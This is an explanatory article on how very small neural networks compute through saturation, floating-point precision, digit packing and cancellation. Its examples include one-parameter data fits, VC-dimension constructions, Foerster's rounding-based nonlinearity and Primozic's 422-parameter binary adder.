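# Minimal neural networks that rely on saturation, numerical precision and cancellation instead of readable logic

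## Small networks and what it means to read them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of one simple calculation. Its parameters, the numbers stored in it, determine what the function does. Large language models have billions of parameters. Researchers and hobbyists have also looked for the fewest that can do a given task, and have built networks that add two ten-digit numbers using between five and sixty parameters. Sometimes a person works out the parameters analytically, which produces a hand-coded network. More often the network is trained, meaning that a program called an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

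Many of the best-documented minimal networks do not reduce to logic gates, counters or rules that a person could write on a card, even though they have so few parameters. Their arithmetic works only because certain weights are very large, or because a number is correct to its seventh digit. To see why, a reader needs to know what the parts of a network compute and how a computer stores numbers.

### Units, layers and networks

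A neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. For inputs x₁, x₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … and bias b, the sum is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and the output f(z) is the unit's activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and bias 0.5. The inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 produce z = 0.87, which the activation function turns into 0.70. The weights and the bias are the unit's parameters, though people disagree about which numbers to count as parameters in several of the smallest networks.

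The function in that example is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Tanh has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1. ReLU, the simplest of the common choices, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of ReLU units therefore computes a piecewise-linear function, made of flat pieces that meet where a unit switches on or off. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth and flatten out at both ends. The sigmoid of 10 is already 0.99995, so increasing z further barely changes it. A unit is saturated when its input falls in one of these flat regions. Jurafsky and Martin explain that saturation hinders training because the optimiser relies on the slope, which is almost zero there.

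Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simple version that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in a later draft of the same textbook, the new state is h_t = g(U·h_{t−1} + W·x_t), where x_t is the current input, h_{t−1} is the previous state, U and W are tables of weights, and g is an activation function. Every step uses the same U and W, so a sequence of a thousand items needs no more parameters than a sequence of two. The state has to hold everything the network retains about earlier items.

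A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has no such loop inside its layers. Each item of the sequence, or token, has its own vector (a list of numbers), and a step called attention combines the vector at one position with those at earlier positions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the calculation in its transformer chapter. Three tables of weights turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The attention score between the current token and an earlier one is the dot product of the current query and the earlier key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive shares that sum to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. In an example from the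 book's 2024 draft, softmax gives a score of 3.2 a share of 0.74 and the next-highest score, 1.2, a share of 0.10. The top score's share approaches 1 as the gap between it and the other scores grows.

The feedforward part follows attention. It is a small two-layer network of ordinary units that applies the same weights to each position separately. Both parts add their results to the position's existing vector. Before each part, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a moderate range.

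### A network anyone can read

Logical AND takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 only when both are 1. A single threshold unit can compute it by outputting 1 when z, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Jurafsky and Martin set both weights to 1 and the bias to −1. The University of Washington's *Introduction to Machine Learning (Non-Majors)* uses the same weights with a bias of −1.5.

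| x₁ | x₂ | AND | z with bias −1 | z with bias −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each unit has three parameters and can be described in one line as adding the inputs and checking whether the total exceeds a threshold of 1 or 1.5. The units differ in how much error they tolerate. With a bias of −1, two of the four sums fall exactly on the threshold, and the unit gets them right only because the convention maps z = 0 to the output 0. If one input is 0 and the other arrives as 1.001 instead of 1, the unit gives the wrong answer. With a bias of −1.5, every sum is at least 0.5 away from the threshold, a distance called the margin.

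No single threshold unit can compute exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one input is 1. Such a unit divides the plane of its two inputs with one straight line, and no line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Jurafsky and Martin show a solution with three ReLU units. The first computes x₁ + x₂, the second computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 (or 0 when that is negative), and the third subtracts twice the second from the first. When both inputs are 1, the result is 2 − 2×1 = 0. This network is also easy to describe in words, since it counts the ones and subtracts two if there are two.

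### The hope behind pruning

Pruning means removing weights or units from a trained network while keeping it able to do its task. Engineers prune to save memory and time. Someone who wants to understand the network may also hope that it contains a small, discrete program, which will remain once the surplus arithmetic is removed. This is a natural idea because today's units descend from the McCulloch-Pitts neuron of 1943, a model that propositional logic could describe.

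Some small networks are easy to read. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, a blog post about experiments with tiny networks, includes a recurrent network trained to output 1 whenever the current input and the previous one are both 1. Training found a solution with the fewest parameters the architecture allowed. A weight of 1 copies the current input into the state, and a weight of 0 discards the older state. The output unit multiplies the current input and the stored one by 1/3 each, and any total of 0.5 or more counts as 1. The possible totals are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. This is the AND unit with a bias of −1.5, with its weights and bias divided by three.

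The same author later trimmed a network that adds binary numbers and found weights that double from one bit to the next, rather than the combination of logic gates they had imagined.

Even a small trained network can be hard to read as logic. A threshold function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. AIhub's *TELL explaining neural networks using logic* (2025), which presents a method for learning logical rules, replaces it with a sigmoid, and still describes the design of networks that can learn such rules as "far from straightforward". A sigmoid unit with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1.5 outputs 0.62 when both inputs are 1 and 0.38 when only one is, so it only loosely approximates an AND gate. Training does not require a closer approximation, since any weights and biases that lower the error will do. Pruning does not require one either, because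 it reduces the number of parameters without limiting how large the remaining weights may be or how many of their digits matter.

### How a computer stores a real number

Computers hold most non-integer numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed count of significant digits. For example, −6.25 is −1.1001 × 2², where 1.1001 is in binary. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) lists the standard formats, including the ones programmers usually call float32, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, and float64, which keeps 53. One decimal digit carries as much information as about 3.32 binary digits, so float32 holds about 7 decimal digits and float64 about 16. Neural-network training often uses less precise formats such as bfloat16, which keeps 8 significant binary digits, equivalent to fewer than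 three decimal digits.

The exponent sets the range. At full precision, float32 covers magnitudes from about 1.2 × 10^−38 to 3.4 × 10^38, and float64 from about 2.2 × 10^−308 to 1.8 × 10^308. Because the number of significant digits is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow as the numbers get larger. Consecutive float32 numbers are about 0.0000001 apart just above 1 but 2 apart just above 16,777,216 (2^24), so float32 cannot represent 16,777,217.

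When a result falls between two numbers the format can represent, the computer rounds it, normally to the nearer one. Goldberg points out in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* that even 0.1 needs rounding, because its binary expansion never ends. A single rounding in float32 changes a number in the normal range by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. This change is harmless in most calculations and occasionally useful. For example, adding 10^−8 to 1 in float32 gives exactly 1, so rounding can remove a small unwanted remainder.

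Underflow is the corresponding effect at the bottom of the range. A float32 number starts to lose significant digits below 1.2 × 10^−38, and anything much below 10^−45 becomes 0. If a token's score is 110 below the top score, its softmax weight in exact arithmetic is positive but at most e^−110, roughly 1.7 × 10^−48, so float32 rounds it to zero.

### Four numerical tricks

Four ways of exploiting this arithmetic recur in the smallest networks. The first is saturation, in which large weights make a smooth function behave like a switch without adding parameters. Multiplying the parameters of the vague sigmoid gate by 20 gives two weights of 20 and a bias of −30. Its output is then 0.99995 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.00005 otherwise. If these parameters are doubled, float32 rounds the upper value to exactly 1.

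A network can also pack several digits into one activation. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 turn the digits 3, 4 and 7 into 347. This is place-value coding, as in ordinary written numbers, and it works for binary digits with weights 1, 2, 4 and 8. Packing takes only one weighted sum, but recovering the 4 is harder. As the total grows, the middle digit repeatedly rises from 0 to 9 and drops back to 0, and a single ReLU or sigmoid unit cannot reproduce this pattern. Numerical precision limits how many digits can be packed this way. For example, float32 cannot represent every eight-digit whole number exactly.

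The AND unit with bias −1, described earlier, depends on an exact linear boundary. That boundary, the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, passes through two of the four points the unit has to classify.

Finally, cancellation produces a small answer from large terms, as in 1,000,001 − 1,000,000 = 1. An error of one part in a million in either term can erase the answer or double it. As an example, Goldberg evaluates b² − 4ac in three-digit decimal arithmetic, with b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28. The true value is 0.0292, but the two terms round to 11.2 and 11.1, and their difference is 0.1, more than three times too large. The subtraction is exact, so the error comes entirely from rounding the two terms. When the terms have no rounding error, cancellation does no damage, and Goldberg calls it benign. The cancellation 2 − 2×1 in the XOR network is benign because computers store small whole numbers exactly.

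In practice the tricks run together. Packing many digits calls for large weights, and comparing two packed numbers means subtracting one from the other.

### What counts as readable

From here on, a readable solution means a network whose workings a person can restate as a short program or set of rules, with each step matched to identifiable parts of the network and the whole account checked against the network's behaviour. The restatement must be short because a printout of any network's weights and operations is already a complete program. Its steps must match parts of the network because "it adds the two numbers" is true of any network that adds, however it does so. It must also predict what the network does, including on inputs where the network fails, because a plausible account of the parts may still be wrong.

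Others could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, is still unsettled, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses its unanswered questions at length. No one has fixed how short a short program must be, and the answer depends partly on the reader. An electrical engineer who sees weights that double from one input to the next may recognise a digital-to-analog converter, the circuit that turns bits into a voltage, while someone else may see only a column of decimals. People also disagree about whether each step has to be a logical operation. If "form the number 347" counts as a step, then some networks that rely on numerical tricks are readable.

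A short description of a network may hold for exact real numbers but fail in float32, or hold in float32 only because rounding removes an error that float64 would keep. Ordinary programs seldom have this problem. When it occurs, the description should include the number format as well as the weights.

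## One number that stores a whole dataset

A real number has infinitely many digits, so one number can in principle hold any amount of data. Steven Piantadosi's *One Parameter Is Always Enough* (2018) and Boué's *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) each use this fact to give a smooth formula that fits any finite list of values with one adjustable parameter. Both formulas rely on place-value coding, as the number 347 does, but with many more digits.

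### Writing the data into the digits

Take the values 5, 2, 7 and 0. In three binary digits each, they are 101, 010, 111 and 000. Placed one after another behind a binary point, they form 0.101010111000, which is 0.669921875 in decimal. To recover the third value, multiply by 64, which moves the point six binary places to the right and gives 42.875. Drop the whole part, which contains the 5 and the 2, and multiply the remaining 0.875 by 8 to get 7. The same procedure recovers every value:

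| Value | Multiply by | Keep the fraction | Multiply by 8 | Whole part | Whole part if the stored number is 0.001 too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.669921875 | 5.359375 | 5 | 5 |
| 2nd | 8 | 0.359375 | 2.875 | 2 | 2 |
| 3rd | 64 | 0.875 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4th | 512 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The procedure repeats the doubling map, which doubles a number and drops the whole part: D(a) = 2a mod 1. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that crossed the binary point. If each value takes τ bits, kτ doublings bring value number k, counting from 0, to the front. The digits behind it add less than 1/2^τ, so the error is always smaller than that.

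Errors in the stored number also double at each step. An error of 0.001 grows to 0.512 after nine doublings, so the first three values are correct but the fourth comes out as 4 instead of 0. The doubling map is a standard example of chaos because its later behaviour depends strongly on the last digits of the starting number.

The number format therefore limits how much data fits. Float32 has 24 significant bits, enough for eight three-bit values, and float64 has 53, enough for 17. Decoding is exact up to that limit because multiplying by a power of two and removing the whole part cause no rounding error. Some of the transformers that add ten-digit numbers need float64 because they also pack several digits into one number.

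### A smooth formula with one parameter

The doubling map jumps from 1 back to 0 at a = 1/2, so it does not give a smooth curve. Boué's formula does:

f_α(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x = 0, 1, 2, … selects a data value, τ again sets the number of bits per value, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the parameter fitted to the data. The data must first be scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The derivation starts from the logistic map, which replaces a number z with 4z(1 − z). If z = sin²(2πa), then 1 − z = cos²(2πa), and the new value is 4 sin²(2πa) cos²(2πa) = sin²(4πa), so a has doubled. Dropping the whole part of 2a changes nothing because sin² repeats, so each step of the smooth logistic map on z is a step of the doubling map on a. Starting from a₀, the result after xτ steps is sin²(2π · 2^(xτ) · a₀). Setting α = sin²(2πa₀), which means 2πa₀ = arcsin √α, gives the formula.

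To choose α, Boué converts each data value y to arcsin(√y)/2π, writes each result in τ bits, joins the bits to make a₀, and computes α from a₀. The sine can multiply an error by up to 2π, so with eight bits per value, the maximum error rises from about 0.004 for the plain doubling map to about 0.025.

Piantadosi's formula also comes from the logistic map. It can approximate any finite set of points whose x values are whole numbers and whose y values lie between 0 and 1, according to the abstract quoted in the LessWrong discussion *A simple function of one parameter*. For any fixed tolerance, some value of the parameter brings the curve within that tolerance of every point. Mother Jones' *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018) reproduced Piantadosi's demonstration, a scatter plot of an elephant, and his remark that the equation is "not novel mathematically".

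The factor 2^(xτ) makes the wave oscillate faster as x increases, which lets it fit data that an ordinary sine wave cannot. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion worked out that no curve sin(ax + b) comes close to all three of the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). A sine wave that is zero at 0 and at 1 is also zero at 2.

### What the single parameter costs

Boué encodes 50 random numbers at eight bits each, which takes 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits. He also produces small colour images of 3,072 values, and at eight bits per value each image would need 24,576 bits. Standard number formats are far less precise, so his code uses a Python library that does arithmetic with as many digits as the user chooses.

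α re-encodes the dataset without compressing it, and the formula does not predict anything. Boué fits 95 daily values of the S&P 500 stock index with an α of about 230 decimal digits. From day 96 on, the curve takes random values within the range of the earlier ones, because the digits that encode the data have run out.

The economist Alex Tabarrok concluded from Piantadosi's paper that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is wrong, since a model with one parameter can overfit. Commenters on LessWrong replied that careful versions of the principle count the bits in the parameters, and that 1,000 bits of data need a parameter of at least 1,000 bits. They are right, and their argument rules out the number of parameters as a measure of simplicity without refuting Occam's razor. Boué reaches a similar conclusion and recommends measures such as description length. The model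 also arguably has more than one parameter, because someone has to choose τ.

How readable such a fit is depends on the number. Anyone who knows the block length can read the data from the digits of 0.669921875. The digits of α look arbitrary unless the reader knows to take the arcsine of its square root. In both cases, the shortest complete description of the fit is a decoding rule and a table of the data. Random values, such as Boué's 50 numbers, have no underlying rule to find.

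### One weight, any number of labels

A unit that outputs the sign of sin(ωx) can sort numbers x into two classes with a single weight, ω. Learning theory measures the capacity of a family of such classifiers by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition. A family of classifiers shatters a set of m points if its members can between them produce all 2^m two-class labellings of the points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

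A threshold unit with two inputs can shatter three points that do not lie on one line, meaning it can produce every labelling of them, but it cannot shatter any set of four. For example, it cannot produce the XOR labelling on the corners of a square. Its VC dimension is therefore 3, the same as its number of parameters. The two numbers often match, but a problem set from the University of Washington (2026) gives the family of sine waves as a counterexample, which is "very complex and even not learnable" despite having a single parameter.

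LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension*, a teaching page from a French computer-science laboratory, proves that the sine family has infinite VC dimension by writing the labels into the decimal digits of 2ω. The points are 2π/10, 2π/100, 2π/1000, .... The last digit of 2ω is always 1. The tens digit is 1 if the first point's label is negative and 0 if it is positive. The hundreds digit encodes the second point's label in the same way, and so on.

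For the labels −, +, −, this gives 2ω = 1011 and ω = 505.5. Multiplying ω by the three points gives 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Unless t is a whole number, the sine of tπ is negative when the whole part of t is odd and positive when it is even. The whole parts here are 101, 10 and 1, so the signs are −, +, −. The extra 1 at the end of 2ω keeps t from being a whole number, which would make the sine zero.

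This works for any number of points, but every label uses a decimal digit. Float64 can store the necessary ω exactly for up to 15 points, and float32 for up to 7. Spacing the points by factors of 2 would cut this to one binary digit per label.

The points also have to be chosen carefully. For example, no ω gives the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels +, +, −, +. If sin ω and sin 2ω are both positive, then ω lies between 0 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π. If sin 3ω is negative as well, ω lies between π/3 and π/2, so sin 4ω is also negative.

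### Reading bits with ReLU units

Networks of ReLU units cannot match the sine wave, which crosses zero infinitely often, because their output consists of a limited number of straight pieces. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of a network with W parameters in L layers is at most on the order of W·L·log W, which still allows many more labels than parameters. To show that networks can nearly reach this limit, they refine bit extraction, a 1998 technique for decoding information packed into weights.

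The network stores n numbers of m bits each as the weights of its first unit. An input consists of n entries that select one of the stored numbers and m entries that select a bit position. In each group, a single entry is 1 and the rest are 0, so the first unit's weighted sum is simply the selected number. The later layers peel off its bits from the front. In the simplest version they do this one bit at a time:

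1. A few units test whether the number is at least 1/2, in which case its leading bit is 1. ReLU units cannot jump from 0 to 1, so they use a ramp with a slope of 2^(m+2). It is steep enough to rise from 0 to 1 within a quarter of the gap between neighbouring m-bit numbers.
2. Another unit doubles the number and subtracts the leading bit, which is the doubling map again. The result goes to the next group of layers.
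3. Once all the bits are out, a ReLU version of the AND gate compares each bit with the input entry for its position. Only the selected bit can get through.

This version has 2 + n + 32m parameters in 3 + 5m layers. With n = 1,000 and m = 20, it has 1,642 parameters in 103 layers and can fit any labelling of 20,000 inputs. Switching from one labelling to another changes only the 1,000 stored weights. Each stored weight needs 20 bits, and the ramps need weights of about four million.

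Packing the bits into a number takes one weighted sum, and most of the network's layers are there to unpack them. As a whole number runs from 0 to 2^m − 1, its last binary digit changes 2^m − 1 times, and the network's output needs enough straight pieces to follow those changes. Bartlett and colleagues prove that this limits m to the order of L·log(W/L) for a network with L layers and W parameters, so longer packed numbers require more layers or far more parameters. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes a version whose layers all have the same fixed width. With a number of layers proportional to n, it reproduces any chosen bits at n² equally spaced points.

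### Memorising N points with about √N parameters

The VC dimension only requires one set of points that suits the network. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) construct a ReLU network that correctly labels any N points that are not too close together. It is 12 units wide, and its number of parameters grows roughly as √N, or more exactly as √(N log N) under mild conditions on the data. Citing earlier work, they note that without a minimum distance between points, some sets of N points require a number of parameters proportional to N.

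The network projects the N points onto a line, keeping them at least 2 apart, and sorts them into about √(N log N) groups of neighbours. Each group gets two very long whole numbers. One contains the positions of all its points, rounded down and joined end to end, and the other contains their labels in the same order. Given an input, the network finds the pair of numbers for that input's group, extracts the positions one at a time and compares each with the input. When a position matches, it outputs the corresponding label.

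For a million points, this means about 4,500 groups of 224 points. Each position takes at least 44 bits in this construction, so the number that holds a group's positions is almost 10,000 bits long, while a float64 has 53 bits of precision.

Vardi and colleagues also prove that no design could avoid such weights, mainly by counting the settings a network can have. A network with fixed wiring and W weights of B bits each has at most 2^(WB) settings. N points can be labelled with two classes in 2^N ways, so a network that can produce every labelling needs W × B to be at least N. A float32 number occupies 32 bits, so a float32 network with fixed wiring needs at least 31,250 parameters to be able to memorise every labelling of a million points. The theorem also covers networks whose wiring can vary, which adds a term of order W log W.

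In the other direction, they show that weights of about B bits are enough for a network with about N/B parameters to memorize N labelled points, ignoring logarithmic factors, for any B up to √N. Cutting the parameters by a factor of ten therefore means making each weight about ten times as long. Increasing the weights beyond √N bits doesn't reduce the parameter count further, because a ReLU network with W parameters cannot shatter more than about W² points, however precise its weights are. With enough precision, the weights can hold any amount of information, but the parameter count limits how much of it a ReLU network can use. That limit is far higher than one label per parameter.

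All of these networks are hand-coded. Vardi and colleagues left open whether standard training could find a network that memorises N points with far fewer than N parameters.

### Rounding as an activation function

Rounding only does harm in these constructions, because it deletes stored digits. But Jakob Foerster used rounding to compute in OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017). A linear network has no activation functions, so in exact arithmetic its layers collapse into one. For example, two layers that multiply by 3 and by 5 are equivalent to one that multiplies by 15, and the same holds for tables of weights. With exact arithmetic, a linear network can therefore separate classes only with straight boundaries, however many layers it has.

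Float32 arithmetic departs from this near zero. Float32 numbers below 2^−126 in magnitude have fewer significant digits, and some software replaces them with 0 to save time. TensorFlow, the library Foerster used, did so in every operation except matrix multiplication. Adding 0.4 × 2^−126 and 0.5 × 2^−126 and then multiplying the sum by 2^126 therefore gives 0, but multiplying each term by 2^126 before adding gives 0.9.

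Foerster's network divides its activations by 2^125 in the first layer and multiplies them by 2^125 at the end. On that scale, the cutoff of 2^−126 corresponds to 0.5. The cutoff therefore acts as an activation function, although the code doesn't contain one. Each hidden unit passes on 0 if its weighted sum z is between −0.5 and 0.5, and otherwise passes on z unchanged.

Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, computes slopes with the rules of calculus and so treats the network as exactly linear. Foerster used evolution strategies instead, which change the parameters at random, measure the results, and move towards the changes that helped. The task was MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits:

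| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with activations near 2^−126 | over 99% | 96.7% |

The comparison changes both the optimiser and the scale of the activations. Running evolution strategies at an ordinary scale would have separated their effects. Still, changing the optimiser cannot give a truly linear network curved boundaries, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to the rounding.

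The network has 669,706 parameters, so it is far from minimal, but it is a clear case in which weights and operations alone do not determine what a network computes. If the software kept the less precise numbers below 2^−126, the cutoff would fall from 0.5 to less than a ten-millionth on the same scale, and the same weights would give an almost perfectly linear network. In float64, these activations would be far from the cutoff because the format has a much wider range.

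## A 422-parameter network that adds by summing weighted bits

People designed the digit-packing networks described so far by hand, but training can arrive at the same idea. Casey Primozic's *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* (2023) analyzes one example, a small network he trained to add two 8-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 255). Totals above 255 wrap around, so 255 + 1 gives 0.

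Primozic expected the network to learn something like the standard adder circuit, which uses about five logic gates for each binary place. The gates take one bit from each number and a carry from the place below, and produce one bit of the answer and a carry for the place above. Adding 11111111 and 00000001 sends a carry through all eight places, so he guessed that the network would need at least eight layers. He started with five layers and several thousand parameters, and kept removing layers and units. With only three layers of 12, 10 and 8 units, training still produced networks that correctly added all 32,385 pairs of numbers he checked, about half of the 65,536 possible ordered pairs. At that size, though, success depended on lucky starting weights. With 16 input bits, the three layers have 204, 130 and 88 parameters, or 422 in total.

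### The Ameo activation function

The second and third layers use tanh. The first uses Ameo, an activation function that Primozic had designed for binary logic. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* describes several variants with the same turning points. In the simplest one, the output is −1 for any input up to −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at −1, falls to −1 at 1, rises back to 1 at 3 and stays there. Between −4 and 4, its sign therefore changes at −2, 0 and 2, like that of a wave with a period of 4. The adder uses a smoother variant that stays close to 1 or −1 over more of its range.

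Because Ameo crosses zero three times, a single unit can compute XOR. Primozic writes a binary 0 as −1 and a binary 1 as +1. With two weights of 1 and a bias of −1, the weighted sum is −3 when both bits are 0, −1 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are. Ameo turns these sums into −1, 1 and −1. One unit can exactly represent all 16 logical functions of two inputs and 224 of the 256 functions of three inputs, which made this network a good place to look for learned logic gates.

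### Weights that double from bit to bit

Primozic could not make sense of the trained weights at first, but many were close to round values such as 0, 0.5, 1 and −0.25. At intervals during training, he replaced every parameter near such a value with the value itself, then let the optimiser adjust the network. After several rounds the network was perfect again, and its first layer had a visible pattern. One of the 12 units has a bias of −0.125 and these weights:

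| Place value of the bit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for the first number | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.466 | −1 | 0 |
| Weight for the second number | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.465 | 1 | 0 |

The rounding made the doubling easier to see but did not create it. Another unit's weights on the three lowest bits of the first number are 0.367, 0.730 and 1.456. None is a round value, but each after the first is 1.99 times the one before.

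Each bit's weight is double that of the bit below it, so the weighted sum turns the bits into a single analog value, as in a digital-to-analog converter. The two input numbers use the same weights, so the unit adds them before applying its activation function. The weighted sum rises by 0.25 whenever the total of the two numbers rises by 1, so a rise of 16 in the total moves the weighted sum by 4, one full period of the Ameo wave.

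That is the right period for the 8s digit, which is 0 for the first eight totals, counting up from 0, then 1 for the next eight, and then repeats. In general, the digit with place value p repeats with period 2p. Bits above that place add whole periods without changing the digit, so the unit can give them a weight of 0. Ignoring them also keeps the remaining total below two periods, so a function with only three zero crossings is enough.

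The −1 in the table only turns that unit's wave upside down, because reversing the sign of a weight of 1 raises or lowers the weighted sum by 2, which is half a period. The unit's output is negative when the 8s digit is 1 and positive when it is 0.

### Adding 75 and 214

In binary, 75 is 01001011 and 214 is 11010110. Their total is 289, which wraps to 33, or 00100001. The digits can be read from waves with periods of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 by dividing 289 by each period. The remainder is 1 for periods 2 through 32 and 33 for the longer ones. A digit is 1 when the remainder falls in the upper half of its period. This happens only for periods 2 and 64, so the 1s and 32s digits are 1 and the rest are 0. The wrap-around needs no extra step, because 289 and 33 differ by 256, which every period divides.

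For the 8s digit, the trained unit receives 0.125 − 0.125 from the lowest bits, 0.25 + 0.25 from the 2s, almost nothing from the 4s, −1 − 1 from the 8s and −0.125 from the bias. The sum is about −1.63. Two other units follow the same pattern for the next two digits. With the straight-line version of Ameo, Primozic's weights give:

| Digit | Weighted sum | Output | Meaning, with the sign reversed |
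|---|---|---|---|
| 8s | −1.63 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 16s | 2.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 32s | 1.90 | −0.10 | 1 |

All three signs are right, but the outputs are far from the targets of −1 and 1. The 32s output is the weakest because 33 is just past 32, where the wave crosses zero. The tanh layers push the outputs closer to the targets by saturating. For example, a tanh unit with a weight of −10 would turn the three outputs into −1.00, −0.95 and 0.76, and a second one with a weight of 5 would raise the 0.76 to 0.999. Applying tanh repeatedly in this way turns a rounded wave into a nearly square one.

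Some digits have no first-layer unit of their own, and the later layers build them by combining several waves. Primozic translated one such combination into −sin(x/2) + sin(x/4) − sin(x/6), noticed that it resembles sin(x/2 + π), and wondered whether it was the start of an infinite series. A simpler explanation is that the first term, −sin(x/2), already equals sin(x/2 + π) exactly, and the other two terms only distort it.

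The wave explanation does not cover everything the network does. The unit for the 64s digit has a weight of 0 on the lowest bits, where the doubling pattern would give 1/64, so its weighted sum is the same for 63 + 0 and 63 + 1, although the 64s digit is 0 in the first answer and 1 in the second. The later layers need signals from other units to separate the two cases. Primozic's account makes most of the first layer readable as arithmetic but describes the later layers only in general terms.

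### Fewer layers, smaller margins

A network can also add with carries. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described one in 1986 for two-bit numbers and explained how to extend it to any length. Each place has one hidden unit for the carry. Its three inputs are the two bits and the carry from the place below, and it switches on when at least two of them are 1. The output unit adds the same three inputs and subtracts twice the new carry. If all three inputs are 1, the output is 3 − 2 = 1 and the hidden unit passes a carry to the next place.

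Extended to eight bits with wrap-around, this design needs 16 units and 70 weights and biases, counting only the connections it uses. It is smaller than Primozic's network and easier to read. However, each carry depends on the one below, so the signal passes through eight carry units in a row. A network in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) that imitates the standard gate circuit alternates between summing and carrying, and needs up to 16 steps for two 8-bit numbers. Three fully connected layers are too few for such a chain. Primozic's network avoids it by using place-value weights, which reduce the number of layers more than the number of parameters.

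They also reduce the margins. In the carry design, every weighted sum is a small whole number, and a threshold halfway between two adjacent values leaves a margin of 0.5 however long the numbers are. In the place-value design, the unit for place value p has to fit 2p totals into each period of its wave. Even with ideal weights, the total nearest to a zero crossing is 1/p away, while the weighted sum ranges from about −4 to 4. The margin is 0.125 for the 8s digit and 0.008 for the 128s digit. Each further bit halves the margin, which would be 0.00003 for the top digit of a 16-bit adder.

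Rumelhart and colleagues had found the same limit in a different experiment. They forced four input patterns through one hidden unit, and training assigned the patterns activations of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, which later units converted back into patterns. They wrote that this works in principle for any number of patterns, but that the network has to distinguish smaller and smaller differences as the number grows.

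The carry design was harder to train. About half the time, the two-bit adder settled on weights that gave 3 + 3 = 4, because the wrong hidden unit was handling the lowest digit and the carry could not reach the middle digit. With one extra hidden unit, training always succeeded, but the resulting network was harder to understand than the smallest one, which was readable. Rumelhart and colleagues printed an example in which they found it "somewhat difficult to see" why the weights for the middle digit worked.

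### Did the activation function supply the trick?

Ameo looks like a short stretch of a sine wave, so Primozic arguably built the solution into the network and left training to find only the weights. He could not train a network this small with tanh in every layer, and wrote that the result "almost felt like cheating".

He also retrained the network with sin(x) in place of Ameo. It worked similarly, but the weights became fractions of π instead of 1. The change of scale makes sense because a sine wave repeats every 2π and Ameo's wave every 4. The test shows that the solution does not depend on Ameo's exact shape, but it does not answer the objection, because a sine supplies the wave even more directly.

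Wave-shaped activations reduce the number of units needed for this kind of task. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) studied two-layer networks that add several numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Two sine units are enough for any fixed quantity of numbers, whereas the number of ReLU units must grow in proportion to how many numbers are added.

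Still, ReLU networks can use the same strategy. A hand-coded network in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) adds two binary numbers with one hidden layer of eight ReLU units per bit. For each digit of the answer, it sums only the bits at that place and below, as Primozic's units do. The digit is 1 when this total falls in either of two ranges, and four ReLU units can build a flat-topped bump over each range. Adding two 8-bit numbers this way takes 64 hidden units, compared with the 12 Ameo units in Primozic's first layer.

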